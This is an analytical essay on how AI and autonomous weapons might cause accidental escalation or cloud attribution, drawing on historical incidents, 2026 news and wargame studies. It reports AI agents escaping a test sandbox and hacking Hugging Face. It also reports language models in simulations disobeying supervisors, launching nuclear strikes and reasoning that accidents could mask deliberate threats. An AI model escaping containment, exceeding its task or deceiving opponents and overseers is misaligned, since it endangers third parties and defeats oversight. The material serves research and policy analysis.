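At 02:14:00 a Westland camera registers headlights on a wet window as a muzzle flash, although nobody has fired. A second later the Westland gun shoots at the window. Eastland's sensors correctly detect the attack, and its gun returns fire. Westland's sensors then correctly detect the return fire.

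Only the first detection in the exchange is false. After two seconds, even a perfect sensor on either bank would confirm that the other side was shooting, so better sensors can prevent the first shot but cannot end the exchange.

By 02:15 the alert has passed along the line twelve times, and 25 guns are firing on each bank. If a duty officer needs another two minutes to understand what is happening, 73 guns will be firing on each bank by then. In the clash between the human posts, 36 minutes passed between the stray round and the mortar strike. Nobody used that time well, but there was enough of it to make a telephone call.

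### What a flash war needs

The two forces must be close enough for each to detect and hit the other. If Eastland moved its guns out of range, the Westland gun would still shoot at the window, but nothing would shoot back.

Someone must also decide in advance to let the machines return fire. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. A government may therefore give machines this authority because it expects its rival to do so, even if both would prefer to leave the decision to people.

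Neither side has a stop condition it can meet alone, so the guns are in the same deadlock as the human posts were. One side could break it by limiting its guns to 100 rounds, if it accepted that the other bank would fire the last burst.

Finally, the exchange must spread faster than people can review it. Speed determines how much damage the machines do before anyone with authority finds out, though it does not start a flash war.

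False detections may be very rare for any one gun and still occur somewhere. If 2,000 guns each average one false detection in a million nights, the chance of at least one in a year is about 52 per cent. A second sensor that confirmed only one in a thousand of these errors would reduce the expected number to less than one in a thousand years, provided the two sensors were independent.

Fast weapons also increase the fear of being struck first. In the earlier example of crisis stability, being struck first was worth −100, and attacking looked better once the chance of an enemy attack passed 60 per cent. If automated weapons could destroy most of an army in the first minutes of a war, being struck first might be worth −200, and the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. This can happen without any false detection, because the fear affects the people who decide whether to start a war.

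### The flash crash of 2010

In an article for *Foreign Policy* that CNAS (2018) excerpts, Scharre compared battlefields with financial markets. Trading programs can drive prices down within minutes. Regulators have responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent.

In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by two US regulators. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was a continuation rule that ended when a fixed quantity had been sold.

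High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The Dow Jones index lost around 600 points in five minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares at absurd prices. The cause is not entirely settled. Regulators blamed the selling program, but the operator of the futures exchange disputed this, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders.

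The crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted even when each follows a sensible rule. It is weaker evidence about war, because the exchange had authority over every trader and no institution has that authority over two armies. The exchange could pause all trading at once and reverse trades, whereas the damage from a missile strike can't be undone. A pause in fighting can also give either side time to move closer and reload, a risk that a pause in trading doesn't carry.

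A flash war is less likely than a flash crash, partly because travel time and supplies limit physical attacks. Sell orders cost almost nothing and arrive in a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a gun runs out of ammunition. The comparison with a flash crash therefore fits computer networks and short-range guns better than whole armies, which need fuel, transport and further orders before they can widen a war.

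### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

Automated defences have killed people by mistake, but in the best-known cases humans and machines shared the work. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, says that the Aegis radar and computer system of the US cruiser *Vincennes* identified an Iranian airliner as an attacking fighter in July 1988. The US Navy's inquiry reached a different conclusion.

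The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and that they had picked up a military signal. The captain authorised the missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

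The inquiry attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The equipment contributed, because the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. But the ship had measured the altitude correctly, and a human made the fatal decision. A program that relied on the ship's altitude data would have had one less reason to fire.

The Forge also treats the case as an example of escalation, because Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate. They remained bitter about it for decades. However, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the attack, so the fighting did not immediately widen.

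With Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, more of the mistakes came from the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017). In the first case, the software classified the returning Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to judge the warning. They accepted it and fired, killing both airmen.

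In the F-18 case, as Scharre later described it in *Army of None*, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without realising that the system was in automatic mode. Making them ready allowed the computer to fire, and the pilot died. The software made the false detection, but people had chosen automatic mode and misunderstood what it would do.

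Between these two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was right that a radar was tracking him and mistaken only about whose it was. The battery and the F-16 belonged to the same coalition, so their commanders could sort out the error afterwards, whereas two hostile armies would each have had to explain an attack.

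The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

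Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Patriot shootings to argue that automation can reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake. The Forge argues that people are poor at noticing rare faults in a machine they have come to trust, so the number of serious errors its supervisors miss matters more than how often the machine errs.

### MonsterMind and the forged source

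In computer networks, distance offers little protection, and a program can respond to an attack in less than a second. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked secret files, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would look for the patterns of foreign cyberattacks and block them automatically. He said it could also strike back without human involvement.

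The agency declined to comment, and the public evidence that MonsterMind exists comes mostly from Snowden's account. It is therefore a reported plan with no known record of use.

Blocking an attack and striking back carry very different risks. If blocking harmless traffic does a tenth as much harm as blocking an attack prevents, the program should block when the chance of an attack is above about 9 per cent. In the earlier example, where a mistaken reprisal was very harmful, the threshold for striking back was 75 per cent. A program that uses the same threshold for both responses will either block too late or retaliate too soon.

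Snowden objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make one appear to come from Russia, and the American program might then hit a Russian hospital. Among the invented states, Northland could route an attack through a Westland server. Eastland's program would then strike Westland, which would correctly detect an attack from Eastland, and the exchange could continue without further action by Northland.

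Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, considers a more dangerous target, the networks that control a state's nuclear weapons. If a third party attacked them, the state might see the intrusion as preparation for a strike by its main rival. Political scientists call this "catalytic" escalation, because an outsider sets two others against each other. It can happen when humans make the decisions, but automatic retaliation would make it easier, because an attacker who had worked out what triggers the program would know what to forge.

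### A scenario of hard-coded red lines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme case of automatic retaliation. One of its hypothetical futures begins with countries that trade less and have less to lose from a quarrel. They guard their borders with millions of drones, which humans control remotely at first and AI later controls almost completely.

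Political leaders write their red lines into the drones' software. During negotiations they sometimes tighten these rules to look tough. The rules are narrow at first, but they require excessive counterattacks, so a reply to one violation crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it technically difficult, and backing down would make them look weak to their voters. The fighting spreads until it has killed almost everyone.

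Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can avoid. They do not estimate its probability, and a story is not evidence that its events are likely. Its political element is the most plausible. In the invented border clash, the foreign ministers also refused to stop first, although they only had to send an order. The later steps assume much more, including fleets that can keep fighting after the societies that supply them have collapsed.

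### How autonomous weapons engage in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation in which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

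According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its way to the tanks and exploded near people sheltering below. The three deaths therefore resulted from a failure in flight, not from the software mistaking the people for a target.

The investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals, and the group of about six drones sent no radio traffic. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The stronger evidence came from an unencrypted Nvidia computer, which held terrain images for navigation, and code that the experts said listed the types of object the drone could recognise and attack.

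All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw and photographed two similar unexploded drones. Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) repeats the claim that these were the first such deaths. According to Rzeczpospolita, an outside analyst accepted that claim only on condition that the findings are confirmed.

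Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends, he said these tests killed no civilians. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

People still choose the targets for most AI-guided weapons in the war. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a Ukrainian system that automates 95 per cent of an interception but relies on an operator to select the incoming drone and order the strike.

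| Weapon | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with automatic final guidance | choose the target and fly towards it | keeps the drone on target at the end |
| Ukrainian interceptors | choose an incoming drone and order the strike | guides the interceptor and locks on |
| The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, by Ukrainian accounts | program a destination | chooses an object there and attacks it |
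| Patriot in automatic mode | switch on the mode and set its limits | classifies incoming objects and fires |

Of these, only Patriot responds to an enemy launch without a new human order, and it fires at the incoming object. The Molniya had delegated authority and apparently no link for recalling it, but it was not responding to enemy fire and could attack only once. Its use in Zaporizhzhia shows that an army will let software choose a target, but an automatic exchange of fire between two hostile forces remains hypothetical.

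Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational but that armies could build them from cheap civilian parts. Versions of the Nvidia computer sell for as little as $249, which supports the second claim. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An opponent who wanted to cause a false detection could try a similar trick.

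*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an ARI policy paper asking the US Congress to require human involvement, argues that autonomy is the older problem. Earlier autonomous systems worked within narrow limits, such as defending one ship against missiles. In ARI's view, the urgent change is that modern AI is being used in many more settings, at what the US secretary of war has called "wartime speed".

### Machines that can wait

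Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines feel neither fear nor stress, and can wait to return fire because they don't need to protect themselves. An army could program an autonomous gun to take a burst of fire without shooting back, send a recording to headquarters and wait ten minutes. Had Westland used such a gun instead of a sergeant, the Eastland private's stray round would have hit a sandbag and nothing more would have happened.

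Software can also follow rules that frightened soldiers would find hard to follow. It could ignore one attack in three at random, as generous tit-for-tat requires, or never fire more than a quarter of the rounds it received. An opponent who discovers a programmed delay could use it to destroy the guns, so a delay is safest where the guns are expendable and nobody is standing behind them.

A government may also find it easier to accept the loss of a machine. The Forge describes how Iran shot down an unmanned American Global Hawk in 2019. President Trump ordered an attack but called it off less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. Much of the evidence that people retaliate less for a drone than for a crewed aircraft comes from wargames.

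But governments can be more willing to take risks when they might lose a machine rather than a crew. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the base that had launched it, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck targets near Damascus. According to The Forge, Iran would probably not have sent a crewed aircraft. The fighting stopped after Russia intervened, and people had time to decide what to do at each step.

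*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the American research organisation CNA, argues that many common fears about these weapons do not match the technology or how armies use it. A weapon is one part of a longer process in which people plan, check and approve the use of force. CNA judged the real risk behind these fears to be low, but it measured risk by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. A system can have a good record on both and still react badly to an enemy system it has not encountered before. The report also dates from 2018, before either army in Ukraine let drones choose targets.

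Altmann and Sauer note that the danger of "high-tempo fratricide", in which machines kill their own side faster than anyone can intervene, gives commanders their own motive to keep people involved. The Patriot shootings showed this danger on a small scale, with three aircraft and a few batteries.

Human delay has also helped contain past crises. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the absence of a direct great-power war during the Cold War partly to decisions that took hours and to patrons' loose control over their allies and proxies. They expect autonomous systems to reduce both, although they also think AI might help governments manage a crisis. These judgements are qualitative. A programmed pause could restore some of the lost time, but a government that fears losing its guns in the first minute has a strong reason to switch it off.

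## Does AI make it harder to establish who acted, and on whose orders?

An investigator could eventually have questioned the Eastland private about his stray round. If a computer program fires the shot, the investigator has to work out what made it fire, and several explanations may fit the same damage.

Suppose a Westland drone destroys an Eastland radar mast. Eastland's cameras filmed it, so both governments agree on what happened and whose drone it was. The film does not show who ordered the strike, if anyone did.

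| How the strike came about | What Westland's records might contain |
|---|---|
| An officer ordered it | the order, its time and its recipient |
| An officer had allowed the drone to attack anything that met certain conditions | the conditions, and the sensor readings that met them |
| The drone malfunctioned | readings that don't match what was really there |
| Northland tampered with the drone | a software change that no Westland technician made |
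| The drone had orders to map air defences and destroyed the mast to finish the job | an instruction that doesn't mention an attack, then steps the software chose |

A drone that exceeds its task may do the job very well by means that nobody approved, whereas a malfunctioning drone does the job badly.

Eastland needs to know which explanation is right before it responds. A threat of retaliation can't deter a software fault, although it may persuade Westland to test its drones more carefully. If Northland did it, Northland probably wanted Eastland to retaliate against Westland.

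### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in a system meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reports that the agents got out of that system on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve the test. The company calls their actions unintended.

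Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports. He was right, but the agent's sophistication could only narrow the list of suspects.

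OpenAI did not know at first who the intruders were either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the events, drawing on a presentation the company gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it too was a victim. On 19 July it began investigating an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the intruders had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the intruders were its own agents, and it told the public on 21 July.

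A review by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The scale could easily have misled anyone looking for signs of an order, because if 700 people had done this together, an investigator would have looked for their commander. Scale is still evidence of an order in weeks of air strikes, like those between Thailand and Cambodia, because people have to refuel and rearm the aircraft, but it has become unreliable evidence in attacks on computer networks.

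OpenAI also had some warning. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents misusing the test system, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The company shut down part of the system on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests two days later. It has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A hostile government might read this as consent. At the Marco Polo Bridge, Kawabe approved a counterattack by not stopping it, and outsiders would struggle to tell such tacit approval from a failure to see where the agents' behaviour was leading.

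### Why "the machine did it" is hard to check

Suppose Westland says a software fault caused the strike on the radar mast. To prove this, it would have to show that nobody ordered the strike, but an order one officer gives another in a corridor may leave no trace. If engineers reproduced the fault, they would show only that it could have caused the strike. A failed attempt would prove little, because some AI systems respond differently to the same input each time.

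Eastland would find the claim just as hard to disprove. If its spies intercepted no order, Westland may have given none, or it may have delegated the decision to the drone months earlier. A well-chosen target wouldn't prove there was an order either, since the OpenAI agents also had a reason for choosing theirs.

Eastland can learn very little from the excuse itself, because guilty and innocent governments are about equally likely to make it. Suppose Eastland thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Westland ordered the strike. It expects a guilty Westland to blame the software 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent one 95 per cent. After hearing the excuse, Eastland should lower its estimate only slightly, to about 39 per cent.

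An offer to let inspectors read the drone's records would be more informative. Suppose a guilty Westland would make that offer 10 per cent of the time and an innocent one 60 per cent. If Westland makes the offer, the chance that it ordered the strike falls from 40 to 10 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 60 per cent, which is still below the 75 per cent threshold in the earlier example, where a mistaken reprisal would do serious harm. But a government that expects another strike within the hour may not wait to be that certain.

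How Eastland treats the excuse also affects what Westland does next time. If Eastland always accepts it, Westland can order attacks and blame the software, but if Eastland never accepts it, Westland gains nothing by admitting a real fault. The officer who approved the drone's software has the same reason to keep quiet as the Eastland private, since either could face a court-martial.

Eastland can partly avoid this choice by demanding compensation and repairs whatever the cause. After Dogger Bank, Russia offered to compensate the fishermen while maintaining that its admiral had been justified. Eastland could then use force only if Westland keeps flying the drones after a warning. A second strike before Westland has had time to react is weaker evidence of intent, because every drone with the same software may have the same fault.

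### What logs can settle

The Hugging Face case is evidence that investigators can sometimes confidently attribute what an AI system does. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on it, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The agents had coordinated through written messages, which investigators could read afterwards. Soldiers seldom leave such a full record of what they were doing when they opened fire, and historians still don't know who fired first at Lexington or the Marco Polo Bridge.

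AI can also speed up an investigation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. Finding out whose the intruders were still took much longer than stopping them.

More cameras, satellites and microphones should make it easier to establish when somebody fired a shot and from where. But they can't record a conversation inside the other side's headquarters, so they help least in establishing who gave the order.

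How much one side has to trust the other's logs also depends on what it wants to learn. Hugging Face could use its own records to check when the intruders arrived and what they opened, so OpenAI would have taken a risk by publishing a different version. But Hugging Face had no records of what OpenAI had told the agents to do. Similarly, Eastland could check Westland's log of the drone's flight against its own film, but it would have to rely on Westland for any record of the orders.

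Westland could make its logs harder to falsify afterwards by sending a neutral state a short code every hour. A computer would calculate the code from the log file, and any change to the file would change the code. The neutral state could then tell whether Westland had later rewritten its log, but not whether the log was complete and truthful in the first place.

An innocent Westland might still refuse to hand over its logs, because they could teach Eastland how to fool Westland's drones. A neutral inspector could read the logs without passing on the secrets, but both governments would have to trust the inspector and agree on what to inspect. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for their analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the June alert and the decision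 not to stop the test. OpenAI described the alert in its own report, and METR's count made the attack look much larger than before, so the arrangement did not simply protect OpenAI, but an enemy would still ask why the accused had chosen the dates.

The public account of the break-in also changed several times. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack and its description of the data involved. On 30 July it also corrected what it had published about the role of third parties. For example, the people who maintain the security test had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. Dubach attributes the changes to new evidence. Honest investigators often have to correct themselves, but a government that already suspects a lie may treat each correction as proof that it was lied to.

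### What the delays would mean between hostile states

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later.

India waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before it struck Pakistan. A government that waited as long after a cyberattack would have identified the attacker correctly before it struck back if attribution took nine days, but not if it took 84. Either attribution would have come far too late in the invented border clash, which escalated within 36 minutes.

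Hostile states might take longer than OpenAI did to establish who acted, because OpenAI found out by asking its victim for help. An army that discovered stolen enemy passwords in its own network would be unlikely to ask the enemy for new ones. It might also say nothing if it realised that its own software had carried out the attack. But a victim state's intelligence services might identify the source sooner than a company could, because they already watch the most likely attackers.

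Neither incident led to a conflict. Nobody used force, and the victims were a private company and the government of an American ally. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Delangue said, "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicts that this would have caused an international crisis. He gives no evidence, but the prediction is plausible. The US government would have had to decide whether the company was working for the Chinese government. It could have responded without fighting, through sanctions or criminal charges.

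### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead the side that is trying to find out what the other is doing. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and the military began planning a response.

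Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

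CNN's story rests on four unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board it. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. It later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirmed nor denied the episode, and CNN is not known to have issued a correction.

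If the account is accurate, a boarding would have been a deliberate act based on a false belief. War would still have required China to respond with force and the United States to keep fighting. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously predicts a significant diplomatic incident.

The NSA made a similar mistake without AI in 1964, when it combined two unrelated North Vietnamese messages into one report of a battle. A chatbot can make such mistakes faster, and its conclusions look like a human analyst's when they appear in a standard format. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before and that the government had no single standard for checking AI output. Officials caught this error, but military aircraft were already in the air by then.

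Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine made an error, even when it kills people. Air Force Times describes the inquiries into an American strike on a school in Iran during the same war. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had drawn up the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, so people wanted to know whether a human had verified this one. They were still waiting for an official explanation when the article appeared. Old data could have misled a human planner just as easily, so outsiders cannot tell from the mistake alone who or what made it.

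If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had really believed the report or invented it as a pretext. The explanation that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo would have sounded like an excuse, and much of the evidence for it would have been in classified American files.

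## What do wargames and tests of language models show?

Because no flash war is known to have happened, researchers study the danger with wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. A wargame can show that a chain of events is possible, and the players' arguments can show why they made their choices. The game can't show how likely those events are in a real crisis, partly because the players know nobody will die.

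### When automated forces met

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which every side had autonomous weapons. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it.

The players could choose how independently their weapons acted, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The fighting killed people, and the first deaths sharply raised the tension, though Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. The players had chosen the settings deliberately, but Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND called this inadvertent escalation and attributed it to the speed of the autonomous systems.

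One game gives very little evidence of how often this would happen, because it could have escalated this way even if only 5 per cent of such games did. There was also no matching game in which people controlled the same forces, so the scenario or the particular players may explain the result just as well as the machines' speed does.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compared seven games that differed only in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

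All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft is one in 35.

The drone teams joked about the loss, but three of the four worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

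In these games, losing the crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so the deaths alone might explain the difference. Lin-Greenberg tested this by surveying 158 US military officers, who favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone even when the pilot survived. But milder retaliation for drone losses may also encourage attacks on drones, and in another of his wargames players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft.

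Two incidents in 2015 fit his result. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia ignored the loss. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Iran's downing of an American Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019, recounted in The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022), is a less clear case. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, but the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. His remark supports Lin-Greenberg, but he had ordered an attack before calling it off.

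Both governments agreed that Iran had fired, but they disputed the drone's position. The wargame can't show what that dispute contributed to the crisis, because every team knew that its aircraft had been in friendly airspace. The real case can't show this either, because nobody can rerun the crisis with both governments agreeing on where the drone was.

### Language models as national leaders

The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship misled people who then made their own decisions. In other research, the language model itself chooses what a country does. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises an early test that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024.

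In that test, eight copies of a model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained using people's ratings of its answers.

Those models are now old, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models in 2025, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. In some simulations, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

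Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They repeated part of the 2024 test with one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, starting from a situation without a crisis. In some versions they lowered the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words less random. In others they kept the temperature at 1.0 and added about 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

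| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. The results only partly support that conclusion. Escalation still rose during the game in every version they tracked day by day. If 50 words can more than halve the score, a careless or aggressive user could presumably raise it just as easily. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model could do well by giving up something its government considered vital.

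### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models lead two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which could be different. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only descriptions of the options.

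No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem far more restrained.

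Payne also reports that 95 per cent of games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. This figure includes every game with a move valued at 450 or more. Threatening cities is valued at 850 and giving a final warning at 950, although neither involves firing anything, so a game with a severe threat but no nuclear strike could count as nuclear use.

### How the models handled accidents

Payne's games included accidents. Whenever a model chose a move with a value of at least 125, the lowest nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. The program reported the accident to the model whose move it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the more aggressive move.

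Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. This is mostly due to the rule that gave each nuclear-level move a 10 per cent chance of an accident, rather than to carelessness by the models. At that rate, 19 such moves give an 86 per cent chance of at least one accident.

A model could admit an accident in a public statement, as South Korea did when its soldiers fired towards the North by mistake. Claude instead reasoned that an accident its opponent did not know about might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each reasoned that an accident might make them look dangerously unpredictable and help them win.

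These examples come from the side that had the accident, so they show what it hoped its opponent would think, not how the opponent interpreted the move. The game also encouraged a hostile interpretation. If a nuclear move went far beyond what a model had announced, its opponent saw the move in later turns on a list headed "significant past deceptions", which could include accidents.

An honest player's accidents are easier to recognise. Suppose 10 per cent of a player's moves accidentally exceed what it announced. If it otherwise always does what it announces, every move that exceeds an announcement is an accident. If it also deliberately exceeds its announcements in 60 per cent of its other moves, then 64 per cent of all its moves exceed them, and only about one in six of those is an accident. Claude often went beyond its announcements once a crisis turned nuclear, so an opponent would have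 had little reason to suspect an accident.

The two worst accidents both happened to GPT-5.2. In one game it chose a final warning, and in the other it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, but the program turned both moves into all-out nuclear war. Both games ended on that turn, so Gemini, the opponent in each, could not respond. Three footnotes in Payne's paper wrongly say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text correctly says that Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

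### How the rules affect the result

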